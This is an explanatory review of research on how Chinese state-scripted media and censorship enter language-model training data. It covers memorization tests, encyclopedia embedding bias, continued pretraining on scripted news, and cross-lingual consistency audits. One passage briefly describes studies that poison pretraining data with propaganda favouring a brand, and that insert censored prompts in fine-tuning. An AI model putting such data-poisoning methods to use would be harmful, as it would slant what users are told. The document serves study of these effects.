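Waight and colleagues used a statistical method to choose the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text. One typical phrase is a call to follow Xi's doctrine, strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses" and achieve the "Two Upholds". For comparison, they chose 1,000 common phrases from CulturaX documents that had little overlap with the state articles. Many of these were legal notices, such as a website's statement that publishing an article does not mean endorsing it.

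In January 2025, the researchers gave the first ten words of each phrase to five models: GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. They set each model to produce its most probable continuation and compared it with the real ending using edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They divided this number by the length of the longer text and counted a score below 0.4 as memorized. For example, if both endings had 20 characters and differed by seven changes, the score would be 0.35 and the phrase would count as memorized.

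The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, and each did at least as well on these as on the comparison phrases. About half of the memorized state phrases still passed under a stricter limit of 0.2.

Official language is repetitive, so a model might guess the end of a slogan without having memorized it. The researchers tested this by looking up each ten-word opening in a sample of 9.5 million CulturaX documents and recording how it continued. They summarised the variety of continuations as entropy,

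*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of cases with continuation *i*. Entropy is zero if an opening always continues in the same way, and it rises as the continuations become more numerous and more evenly spread. It was zero for 44% of the comparison phrases but for only 6% of the state phrases. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, at least from the web text in the sample, and the models still completed them as often or more often.

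This is good evidence that the models' training data included the phrases, probably many times. It is weaker evidence that the data included the articles containing them, since a slogan can also reach a model through a school website or a foreign journalist's quotation. The researchers therefore ran a harder test with 6,499 scripted articles, each printed by at least 30 newspapers on a single day. They picked three consecutive sentences at random from each article and gave the models the first half. The five models produced 50 successful completions, covering 37 different passages.

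Some of these successes are weaker evidence than others that a model was trained on the text. Four models completed Xi's message of condolence to Russia after a fire on an airliner in Moscow, but his message to Lebanon after the Beirut explosion uses almost the same words, so a model trained on several such messages could complete one it had never seen. A report of an interest rate cut in May 2015 provides stronger evidence. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus all continued it with the correct new loan and deposit rates, in nearly the original wording, which suggests that they were trained on the report or a close copy.

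The researchers chose phrases because a model would be likely to memorize them, so a completion rate of 10% does not mean that 10% of the training text came from the state. A failed completion also does not show that a phrase was absent, since models may reproduce only a small part of their training data. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1% for one older model, GPT-J. Training experiments are needed to test how a model would describe the Party if asked, because a completed slogan does not show this.

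The team repeated the phrase test in 2026 on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports that the newer models completed the phrases at substantially higher rates than the older ones, and that rates for state phrases remained at or above those for general web text. Part of the increase may come from changes in the test. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion website, explains that the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 before. The scoring also now accepts a match anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply has more chances to match. A real increase would also be unsurprising, because larger models generally memorize more.

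### Why the same methods miss deleted text

All these searches start from a known website, article or phrase. A researcher who wants to find a deleted post in a training collection usually has no text to search for.

Deletion can change the results of a search for state-written text. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a collection mention a leader and 200 of them, or 20%, match state articles. If censors had earlier removed another 1,000 documents that criticised him, the rate without censorship would have been 10%. A high match rate on a political subject may therefore reflect both what the state wrote and what it deleted, and the search cannot separate the two effects.

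Archives of censored posts help only a little. A researcher could give a model the first half of a deleted article and see whether it produces the rest. If it did, that would suggest that a copy had survived in the training data, but failure would be only weak evidence that no copy did. Models cannot reproduce most of their training data, and an article that censors removed within a day had little time to be copied often enough for a model to memorize it.

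## What censored and state-written text does to a model trained on it

To find out whether censored or state-written text changes a model's answers, researchers have to train models on different texts and compare the results. For Chinese, one experiment compared simple models of word meaning built from a censored encyclopedia with ones built from an uncensored encyclopedia. Another gave a modern language model extra training on government-scripted news. In both cases the researchers knew what text they were using, and no AI company's rules about sensitive subjects could have caused the differences.

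### A censored encyclopedia and an open one

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared Baidu Baike with Chinese Wikipedia. Encyclopedias are attractive training text because they are large and cover most subjects. In 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, and researchers building Chinese language software increasingly used it.

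Unlike Wikipedia, Baidu Baike requires editors to give their real names and reviews edits before publishing them. Yang and Roberts reported in 2021 that its pages on national leaders, other political figures, political information and the military could cite only government outlets such as Xinhua and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Some subjects had no page, including the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square and the activist Chen Guangcheng. When the researchers tried to create a page on Wu'erkaixi, a leader of the 1989 student protests, the site automatically returned an error.

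Baidu Baike therefore combines deletion, self-censorship and state-written material. A comparison with Wikipedia can measure their joint effect but cannot separate them.

### Measuring the distance from "democracy"

Yang and Roberts studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (300 in their study). The Word2Vec algorithm computes these numbers from a body of text so that words used in similar contexts end up close together, with "purse" near "handbag" and far from "airplane". Before large language models became widespread, developers often downloaded ready-made embeddings and built other software on them.

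Each list of numbers can be pictured as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how closely the words are associated. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a word *t*, such as "democracy", Yang and Roberts calculated

*s*(*t*) = average cosine with positive words − average cosine with negative words.

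They then compared the scores of a whole group of related words in the two encyclopedias:

effect size = (average *s* in Baidu Baike − average *s* in Wikipedia) / standard deviation of *s*.

Suppose "democracy" has a cosine of 0.30 with "stability" and 0.20 with "chaos" in the Wikipedia embeddings, so its score is 0.10. In the Baidu Baike embeddings, the cosines are 0.22 and 0.17, so its score is 0.05. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size is (0.05 − 0.10)/0.10 = −0.5, which is a medium effect by convention. "Democracy" is still closer to "stability" than to "chaos" in both encyclopedias, so a negative effect means only that the word's associations are less favourable in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia.

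The researchers limited their own influence on the choice of words. For most categories, three native speakers agreed on one central word, and the researchers took the 50 words closest to it in each encyclopedia and kept those that fitted. The democracy category had 15 terms, including "multi-party system". The researchers also used two sets of positive and negative words. One came from research on Chinese propaganda, which presents China as stable and prosperous and Western democracies as chaotic and declining. The other was a general Chinese dictionary of approving and disapproving words.

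As a benchmark, they also compared the Wikipedia embeddings with embeddings trained on the *People's Daily* from 1947 to 2016. In the table, a positive number means the category had more favourable associations than in Wikipedia. An asterisk marks a result that would arise no more than 5% of the time if the word vectors were randomly reassigned between the two sources.

| Category | Baidu Baike, stability and chaos words | Baidu Baike, general words | *People's Daily*, stability and chaos words | *People's Daily*, general words |
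|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62* | 0.06 | −0.29 | −0.51* |
| Democracy | −0.50* | −0.56* | −0.40 | −0.97* |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33* | −0.43* | −0.91* |
| Collective action | −0.66* | −0.09 | −0.81* | −0.10 |
| Figures the Party denounces | −0.91* | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| Social control | 0.70* | 0.68* | 0.82* | 0.58* |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73* | 0.31 | 0.84* |
| Communist Party | 1.05* | 1.39* | 1.39* | 1.22* |
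| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27* | 0.29 | 0.22* |
| Figures the Party praises | 0.59* | 1.17* | 1.51* | 1.29* |

Most of the differences are in the direction Yang and Roberts predicted, and Baidu Baike broadly resembles the Party's newspaper. But only four categories give a clear result for Baidu Baike on both sets of words: democracy, social control, the Party and the leaders it praises. Freedom is closer to words like "turmoil" in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, but no closer to disapproving words in general. This fits the official argument that freedom leads to disorder better than it fits a general hostility to freedom.

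The results for denounced figures are inconsistent, and Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike has too little text about these people to give their names strong associations. Chinese Wikipedia, though much smaller, had more pages than Baidu Baike linking to two thirds of them. The category also mixes dissidents such as Liu Xiaobo with the Gang of Four, who helped lead the Cultural Revolution and have few defenders on Wikipedia either.

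This measure can't detect censorship that removes a word completely. A person's name that never appears in a text has no position, favourable or unfavourable, in an embedding trained on that text. Two embeddings can be compared only on words they share, so the researchers had to drop six target words from the comparison between the encyclopedias.

### From word associations to news headlines

To see whether these associations could affect working software, Yang and Roberts built programs that label news headlines as positive or negative. They trained the programs on hand-labelled headlines from Toutiao, a Chinese news app, and tested them on more than 9,000 Google News headlines that contained the politically sensitive words. Each program had two versions, which differed only in whether they used Baidu Baike or Wikipedia embeddings.

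The versions were almost equally accurate. The best of the three types of program was a small neural network, which labelled 82.8% of headlines correctly in the Baidu Baike version and 81.6% in the Wikipedia version. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had a slight reason to choose Baidu Baike, the censored source.

Their mistakes differed, however. The Baidu Baike versions rated headlines about freedom, democracy and collective action more negatively, and gave more positive ratings to headlines about leaders whom the Party praises. One headline reported that Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human readers and the Wikipedia version of the simplest program labelled it positive, but the Baidu Baike version labelled it negative. Another headline blamed freedom for the spread of "cancel culture" in the West, and the Wikipedia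 version wrongly labelled it positive.

The shifts were small, especially in the neural network, and the three types of program showed no consistent difference on surveillance, social control or historical events. Even strong associations in the embeddings therefore do not always appear in a program's output.

The experiment trains the same algorithm on Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia, but the two encyclopedias differ in more than censorship. They also differ in size and, because China blocks Wikipedia, in who writes them. An uncensored mainland encyclopedia might still have described democracy less warmly than Wikipedia does, because its writers held different views. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of censorship from these differences, and consider Chinese Wikipedia the closest available approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike. The same problem affects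 a classifier of censored text that other researchers later trained on the two encyclopedias.

Word embeddings are also much simpler than today's models. They give each word one fixed position, while a large language model represents a word differently in each sentence and can describe several views of democracy in one answer.

### Adding scripted news to Llama 2

Yang and Roberts later worked with Waight and others on the Nature paper on state media. Its third study used continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on a chosen set of documents. The model was the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose original training data contained very little Chinese, and so hardly any Chinese state-coordinated media.

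The researchers trained separate copies of the model on three collections of text. The first was scripted news that the team had identified in earlier work. The second was articles that the newspapers had written themselves, still under state control, each matched to a scripted article by broad topic, year and length. The third was ordinary Chinese web text from CulturaX, matched only by length, from which the researchers had removed documents that shared much wording with state-coordinated media.

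Comparing the two sets of news articles separates the effect of government scripting from that of Chinese newspaper writing in general. The web text shows how much of the change comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind.

To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They saved a copy of each model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the first saved copy was trained on at most about 3.3 million tokens of new text. They then gave all the copies and the original model the same post-training on 6,706 instructions and answers, mostly in English, so that the models would respond to questions.

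The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. An LLM judge, a language model used to assess other models' answers, compared each reply with the original model's reply to the same question. The judge was GPT-4o, and it chose the answer more favourable to China. The result is a win rate:

win rate = questions on which the retrained model's answer was more favourable / all questions.

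A win rate of 50% means no change. After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the win rate for questions in Chinese was almost 80%, or about 115 of the 144 questions. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the training had not simply made the model more positive about everything.

### What the answers looked like

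The win rate measures how often answers became more favourable, but not by how much. Waight and colleagues illustrate the size of the change with the question "Is China an autocracy?", asked in Chinese. The original model answered yes and described power as concentrated in the central government. After training on 64,000 examples of web text, the model still called China autocratic. The model trained on non-scripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. The model trained on scripted news also answered no, and added that Chinese socialism is a form of democracy and that "China is a democratic country".

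In another example, the original model was asked whether Chinese local elections are fair and just, and replied that they are "to a certain extent". The scripted-news model answered yes and praised the government's strict oversight. The model trained on non-scripted news also began with yes, but then mentioned that the government influences results and that candidates need official approval to stand. The model trained on ordinary web text gave an answer as favourable as the scripted one, and wrongly described China's electoral system as multi-party. Single answers can therefore mislead, so the evidence that scripting has an effect comes from the pattern across all 144 questions.

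That pattern also held when GPT-4o rated each answer on its own, without comparing it to the original model's. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiment on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. Changing the number of additional weights made little difference. Meta has long since replaced both models, and the team's 2026 update with newer models covers other parts of the paper but not this experiment.

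### How the effect spread to other languages

The researchers also asked the scripted-news model the questions about China in languages it had not seen in the extra training. The effect was strongest in Traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. This order matches how many tokens each language shares with Simplified Chinese. Many characters are identical in the two Chinese scripts, and Japanese also uses many Chinese characters. When a model learns a new association for a character, the change can affect every language that uses it. The effect was weaker in Vietnamese, which has borrowed many Chinese words but spells them in the Latin alphabet. Answers in English also became more favourable, though less so than answers in Chinese.

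This spread makes other languages a less reliable stand-in for a model untouched by state control. Suppose that state-written text raises the share of favourable answers by 30 percentage points in Simplified Chinese, 20 in Traditional Chinese and 5 in English. Comparing the two scripts would show a gap of 10 points, and comparing Simplified Chinese with English would show 25. Both would underestimate the true effect of 30 points. The comparison between scripts would miss most of it, because the overlap between the scripts lets the state's influence pass from one to the other.

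### How far the experiment resembles real training

The comparison between scripted and non-scripted news is the strongest part of the design because both kinds of article came from the same 46 newspapers and the same years. But the topics used to match them were as broad as "business and finance", so an article praising a national economic plan might be matched with one reporting a company's profits. The researchers left out about 13% of the scripted articles because they had no suitable match.

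The comparison with web text is weaker because the researchers matched that text only in length, so much of it presumably had nothing to do with politics. This may partly explain why scripted news, which discussed the subjects of the questions, changed the answers more. None of the three collections contained Chinese-language political reporting from outside the state's control, such as a Taiwanese newspaper's coverage of the same events. The experiment therefore cannot show whether training on an equal amount of independent news would make a model more critical of the government.

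The timing probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary training. The scripted news came at the end of pretraining, and recent training data tends to influence a model more. A commercial developer would mix such articles with trillions of other tokens. Llama 2's earlier training data also contained little Chinese text to offset the new material.

Translating the post-training instructions and answers into Chinese made the effect smaller for all three collections. Commercial developers post-train their models far more heavily and in many languages, so some of the slant from pretraining may not remain in the finished product.

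It is less clear whether the amount of scripted news was realistic. All the extra text in that part of the experiment was scripted, while only 1.64% of Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state-coordinated media. But that share amounts to 3.1 million documents, almost 500 times the number of examples that produced the 80% win rate. The share of state text also varies greatly between languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb, an open collection of web text for training models, and found that pages from state media sites made up 0.2% of the Chinese text, 1% of the Russian, 7.8% of the Belarusian and 17.8% of the Uyghur.

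These figures don't measure each government's share of the text in its own language. Li and colleagues count media funded by any state, including editorially independent broadcasters, and their list includes the US-funded Radio Free Asia. They also count only pages on the outlets' own sites, which would miss most of the copied wording that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese. Still, a handful of state-backed outlets supply a much larger share of the available text in Uyghur than in Chinese. If a model's answers depend on that share, Uyghur is a more worrying case than Chinese, which researchers have studied most.

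### Changing the pretraining text itself

A more realistic test would train models from scratch on collections that differ only in how much state-written or censored text they contain. Small models make this affordable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, using text that favoured one commercial brand over another. The models showed a clear slant after pretraining, but post-training mostly removed it in the larger ones. Political slant may behave differently, because the brand preference came from a very small amount of artificial text on a narrow subject, whereas state media and censorship affect thousands of related subjects over many years.

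*R1dacted* (2025) describes an experiment closer to censorship, which added varying numbers of censored prompts about Taiwan to a model's training examples in the later fine-tuning stage. It therefore tests how a model acquires restrictions from its developer rather than from the web. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about the war in Ukraine, leaves changing the training texts and observing the effect on answers to future work.

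Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, has already removed state propaganda from the pretraining data of a large model, which has 30 billion weights and was trained on 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *TildeOpen LLM*. They first excluded websites on blacklists of propaganda outlets. They still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

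Comparing this model with one trained without the filter would have been valuable, but the developers mainly tested language skills and general knowledge. The comparison would also have needed careful interpretation, because a filter that deletes whole topics removes Russian criticism of the war along with the propaganda. In Russian, the filtered model might repeat fewer official claims about Ukraine but also know less about the Russians who opposed the invasion.

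## How far models agree with themselves across languages on ordinary facts

Most tests for the imprint of censorship compare one model's answers in two languages. These tests need a baseline because models also contradict themselves between languages about facts that no government has tried to hide. For *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, which country the city of Dijon is in. It answered France in English, but in Hindi it confused the name with "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil.

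### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in one language. Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which it gives equivalent answers to equivalent questions in different languages. A model that is perfectly accurate in every language is also perfectly consistent, but a consistent model can be wrong. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, give the example of a model that answers in both English and Spanish that the original language of *The Godfather* is Italian, when it is English.

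An older measure of consistency counts only correct answers:

overlap = questions answered correctly in both languages / questions answered correctly in at least one.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in English and 30 in Chinese. Even if it also answers all 30 of those correctly in English, the overlap is 30/60, or 50%, so low accuracy in one language limits the score. Shared mistakes, like the one about *The Godfather*, do not count as agreement.

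Qi and colleagues designed RankC, short for ranking-based consistency, to measure agreement separately from accuracy. Each question comes with a list of *N* candidate answers, which the model ranks by probability in each language. For every *j* from 1 to *N*, the measure compares the top *j* candidates in the two rankings:

*P@j* = number of candidates in both top-*j* lists / *j*.

It then combines these values, giving the most weight to the top of the ranking:

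*wⱼ* = exp(*N* − *j*) / Σₖ exp(*N* − *k*),

score = Σⱼ *wⱼ* × *P@j*.

Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. RankC is the average score over all questions.

Suppose a model ranks three candidates A, B, C in English and B, A, C in Chinese. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first choices differ, so *P@1* is 0. The top two candidates are A and B in both languages, so *P@2* is 1, and *P@3* is always 1 with three candidates. The score is 0.67 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.09 × 1, or about 0.33. It doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

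The questions in the study had about ten candidates each, which gives first place a weight of 0.63. A model that always ranked the same answer first in both languages would therefore score at least 63%, and Qi and colleagues treat this as the mark of high consistency. Low scores are harder to interpret. A model that swapped its top two choices on every question would score 37%, even though its first answer never matched across the two languages, and two unrelated rankings would score about 16% on average.

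### Early results on shared vocabulary

Qi and colleagues tested almost 6,800 questions in 17 languages on models that developers have long since replaced. Average RankC was 32% for both XLM-RoBERTa-large and mT5-large, and 25% for BLOOM-3b. Within the BLOOM family, a fivefold increase in size raised average RankC by only about two points.

The best predictor of consistency between two languages was how many tokens they shared. Consistency had a correlation of up to 0.80 with shared tokens, where 1 would be a perfect match, and a weaker one with how closely the languages were related. Russian and Ukrainian are close relatives and were BLOOM-3b's most consistent pair. But the Russian and Ukrainian versions of a question about where the British politician David Cameron worked had few tokens in common, and the model chose London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian.

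The researchers also edited BLOOM-3b's weights to insert false claims in English, such as that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft. Before and after each edit, they measured how strongly the model preferred the true answer, in this case Apple, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Spanish, which had a RankC of 52% with English, the preference fell from 0.93 to 0.12. In Greek, with a RankC of 24%, it fell only from 0.99 to 0.91. The researchers made just six such edits, but all showed this pattern.

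RankC is still in use, for example in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). Training can also improve accuracy and consistency to different degrees. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) compared several post-training methods using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Ordinary training on correct answers produced the highest accuracy on questions like those used in training. Another method produced the highest consistency, but its gains did not carry over to answers the model wrote freely.

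A fixed list of candidate answers limits political tests, because the interesting answer may be one the researcher did not think of. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) instead had four open models answer freely, ten times at each of two levels of randomness, and compared how often each answer appeared in each language. All four gave unstable answers across languages.

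### Country facts in 13 languages

Aggarwal and colleagues measured how often failures like the one about Dijon occur. They wrote about 800 questions asking which country a city, artist, festival or politician comes from, and translated them into 13 languages to get about 10,000 items. They paired each language with one country, such as Hindi with India. They then tested 14 open models.

Every model made more mistakes when the language did not match the country. Llama 3 70B did best, with errors on 2.4% of questions in the matching language and 9.9% in other languages. For Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google, the rates were 10% and 46%.

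Part of this difference may come from models guessing the country from the language of the question. In the matching group, the correct answer to a Hindi question is always India, so such a guess would always be right. Several models placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English. They may have learned the fact only from Arabic text, or they may have guessed.

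Qi and colleagues cite an earlier study of everyday regional knowledge, which found that models often answered questions about a country better in a language other than its own. It is therefore unclear whether a model should normally answer questions about China better in Chinese than in English.

### Facts recorded in only one language

The closest ordinary parallel to deletion is a fact that people have written about in only one language. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, looked for such facts in Wikipedia articles that existed in one of 12 languages and in none of the other 11. One article, for instance, was about Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The researchers produced 384 questions and translated each into all the other languages. They measured

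transfer score = questions answered correctly in both the original language and another / questions answered correctly in the original language.

GPT-4o scored 67%, Gemini 2.0 Pro 65% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61%. When the question changed language, the best models of early 2025 lost about a third of the facts they could recall. Facts transferred much more easily between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro recalled in Indonesian every fact it could recall in German, but in Japanese it recalled only 23.5% of those it could recall in Portuguese. Each of these two figures comes from fewer than 30 questions.

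Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 62% without hints, 70% when told which language the fact came from, and 76% when also given the article's title. It scored 96% when given the article's text in the original language. The model could read the information across languages, so its main difficulty was recalling it.

The test assumes that a fact is rare in a language's training text if it has no Wikipedia article in that language. Some of these facts probably appeared on other websites in the language, in which case the models transferred even less knowledge between languages than the scores suggest.

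### Results for newer models

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, ran ECLeKTic and two other tests on 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. They argue that the transfer score confuses random variation between runs with differences between languages. A model that answers a question correctly half the time in every language will often be right in German and wrong in Japanese on a single run, even though it handles both languages equally well.

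They therefore asked each question ten times per language and fitted a straight line:

expected accuracy in other languages = *m* × accuracy in the original language.

A model that transferred everything would have an *m* of 1. Two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, both had an *m* of about 0.82, which means that if a model recalls a fact every time in the original language, it recalls it about eight times in ten in another. The larger model had a higher transfer score on ECLeKTic (61%, compared with 53.5%) because it knew more, not because it was better at carrying facts across languages.

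By this measure, models have clearly improved since 2024, although larger models gain less than their accuracy suggests. Bajpai and colleagues consider transfer nearly solved on their two tests of mathematics and reasoning, which leaves local facts as the harder case. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared 30 models on the same trivia in six languages, and several with more than 20 billion weights still varied noticeably between languages. The gap also remains when strong models carry out tasks instead of recalling facts. Within three attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tasks in English and 73.6% in other languages, though flaws in the translated tasks may explain some of the difference.

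Models can also fail to recall widely documented facts. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, used facts that appear in Wikipedia in every language they tested. When asked directly, the model answered 66.5% of questions correctly in English but only 37.3% in Chinese. The researchers then had the model work through each Chinese question 13 times, using a different language each time. At least one attempt was correct for 80.1% of the questions, compared with 63.6% when all 13 attempts were in Chinese. The model's weights therefore contained many facts that had seemed to be missing in Chinese.

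The form of a question can create a gap between languages. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge true statements and false ones made by swapping in the wrong person, place or thing. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88% of the true statements in Korean and 85% in German. But it rejected only 29% of one type of false statement in Korean, compared with 56% in German. It tended to call Korean statements true whatever their content. Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen3 models did not have this problem, although Gemini had also written the test sentences. If researchers only asked a model like Llama to confirm official claims, they could mistake a general tendency to agree for the influence of propaganda.

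### How a model recalls a fact in another language

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers that represent the text. A technique called the logit lens converts the numbers at any layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) used it in *Lost in Multilinguality* to follow factual questions through Llama 2 7B and a small BLOOM model.

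When the researchers asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the early layers encoded the question and showed no sign of an answer. By about layer 9, the model was processing the kind of fact requested, a capital city. At about layer 12 it began to pick out the city, and "Ottawa" appeared in English. At about layer 28 it began converting the answer into Chinese, but the conversion failed and the model answered 多伦多 (Toronto).

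Llama 2's middle layers are close to English because about 90% of its training text was English. BLOOM's training text was only 31% English, and its middle layers produced a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages. Wang and colleagues therefore describe a shared space of concepts that leans towards the languages that dominated training.

A model can fail to recall a fact because it never retrieves the answer in its middle layers, or because it retrieves the answer and then loses it while converting it into the target language. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) counted both kinds of failure in Llama 3.2 3B, using 2,862 facts in English and five other languages. Out of every 1,000 questions, the model answered about 213 correctly. In about 171, the correct English answer appeared around layer 21 but the final answer was wrong. In the other 616, the correct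 English answer never became the top prediction.

Poor translation does not fully explain the conversion failures. When the researchers gave the model the English answers to translate, it got 56% right. They then adjusted its internal numbers during factual questions to make them more like those during translation. With this change, the model successfully converted 68% of correct English answers, up from 40%.

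Wang and colleagues, by contrast, identify conversion as the main cause of inconsistency. The two studies counted different failures. Wang and colleagues looked at facts the model got right in English and wrong in another language, whereas the 616 cases in the other study probably include many facts the model did not know in any language. Both studies used small models, so the proportions may be quite different in current commercial models.

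Languages may also share less stored knowledge than the idea of a common concept space suggests. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) describes experiments that disabled the parts of bilingual models involved in recalling a fact in one language. This generally damaged recall much more in that language than in the other.

### When facts become shared during training

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested copies of OLMo 7B, an open model with public training data, saved during training, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. Accuracy in English reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and then barely improved, although training continued to 1.7 trillion. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off much earlier, while languages in the Latin script, such as French and Catalan, kept improving.

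For each fact, the researchers counted the training documents that contained both its subject and its answer, such as the Chinese words for France and Paris. The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the chance of a correct answer. In Chinese, the best cutoff for predicting recall was 502 documents. Predicting that the model would recall every fact above the cutoff and none below it was right 75% of the time.

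The model still recalled 296 of the Chinese facts below that line. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. This transfer happened mostly early in pretraining and was largely limited to certain types of fact involving names.

Counting documents in real training text cannot fully separate learning in one language from transfer. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, solved this problem by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They trained models from scratch on two languages and controlled how many documents in each language mentioned each fact. For questions in language A, they estimated

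accuracy = *α* + *β*ₐ × documents in A + *β*ᵦ × documents in B,

and calculated the value of a document in the other language as 100 × *β*ᵦ/*β*ₐ. A score of 100% would mean that a document in either language was equally useful.

In a model with 360 million weights, the score was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. A model with 7 billion weights reached 5.9%. At 5.9%, 100 documents in one language help the model answer questions in a second language about as much as six documents in the second language would.

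To find the cause, the researchers made a copy of English in which every token had a different number. The grammar, vocabulary and text were the same, but the model transferred nothing between the two versions. Forcing each token and its copy to share half their internal representation raised the score to 82.7%. This fits Waight and colleagues' experiment, where the effect of scripted news spread most to the languages that share the most tokens with Simplified Chinese.

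Gaber and colleagues' scores measure something different from the ECLeKTic transfer scores of about 65%, which look much better. ECLeKTic measures the share of facts recalled in one language that a large finished model can also produce in another. Gaber and colleagues measured how much each additional document contributes, in much smaller models that had no post-training.

### When censors delete a fact in one language

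Suppose censors cut the number of Chinese documents reporting a riot from 2,000 to 50, while newspapers elsewhere keep their English reports online. A model like OLMo 7B becomes much less likely to recall the riot from Chinese text alone, so it would have to use what it learned from English text. Current models do this more reliably than those of early 2025, but still not every time.

Censorship may hinder transfer more than the ECLeKTic results suggest. Few people had written about Tobias Meister in Japanese, so the model had no competing answer from Japanese text. After the Hotan attack, by contrast, Weibo's censors left the official explanation online. A model asked in Chinese about the cause of such an attack can repeat that explanation without drawing on English text.

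A wrong or missing answer in Chinese is therefore weak evidence of deletion when taken alone, because models also fail on questions about dubbing actors and French cities. A tester needs to know how often the same model fails in the same two languages on ordinary facts that are about as well documented. The tester can also repeat the Chinese question with a hint, or have the model work through it in English. If the correct answer then appears, the model probably learned the fact but had trouble recalling it in Chinese, though this doesn't show whether censorship caused the trouble.

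Censorship can affect a model even when its answers agree across languages. If only people in mainland China recorded an event and censors deleted every account before anyone copied it, the model's training data would contain nothing about the event in Chinese or English. Its answers could then be fully consistent even though the imprint of censorship was equally large in both languages.

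## Tests on sensitive subjects in Chinese

Researchers usually use a paired-prompt audit to test commercial models for the effects of Chinese state control. They ask one model the same question in two languages, or in the two Chinese scripts, and compare the answers. The method needs no access to the model's weights or training data, so it works on any chatbot.

Both prompts must mean the same thing, and because replies vary, the tester should collect several answers to each. The people or programs that score the answers should not know which prompt produced them. The tester also needs neutral questions, since models answer differently in different languages even on subjects that no government censors. For a score *S*, such as the share of answers that express an opinion,

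language gap = *S* in Traditional Chinese − *S* in Simplified Chinese,

excess gap = language gap on sensitive subjects − language gap on neutral subjects.

Suppose a model expresses an opinion about sensitive subjects in 50% of its Traditional Chinese answers and 35% of its Simplified ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the figures for neutral subjects are 20% and 15%, the gap there is 5 points, so the excess gap is 10 points. The excess gap is better evidence of censorship than the raw gap, but it could also reflect sincere differences of opinion between Taiwan and the mainland.

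### The same prompt in two scripts

Ahmed and colleagues compared Simplified with Traditional Chinese because a tester can change the script without changing the wording. Every prompt asked the model to "tell me about" a subject. They avoided multiple-choice questions because earlier work had found that models answer multiple-choice survey questions more or less at random once the tester corrects for the order and labels of the options.

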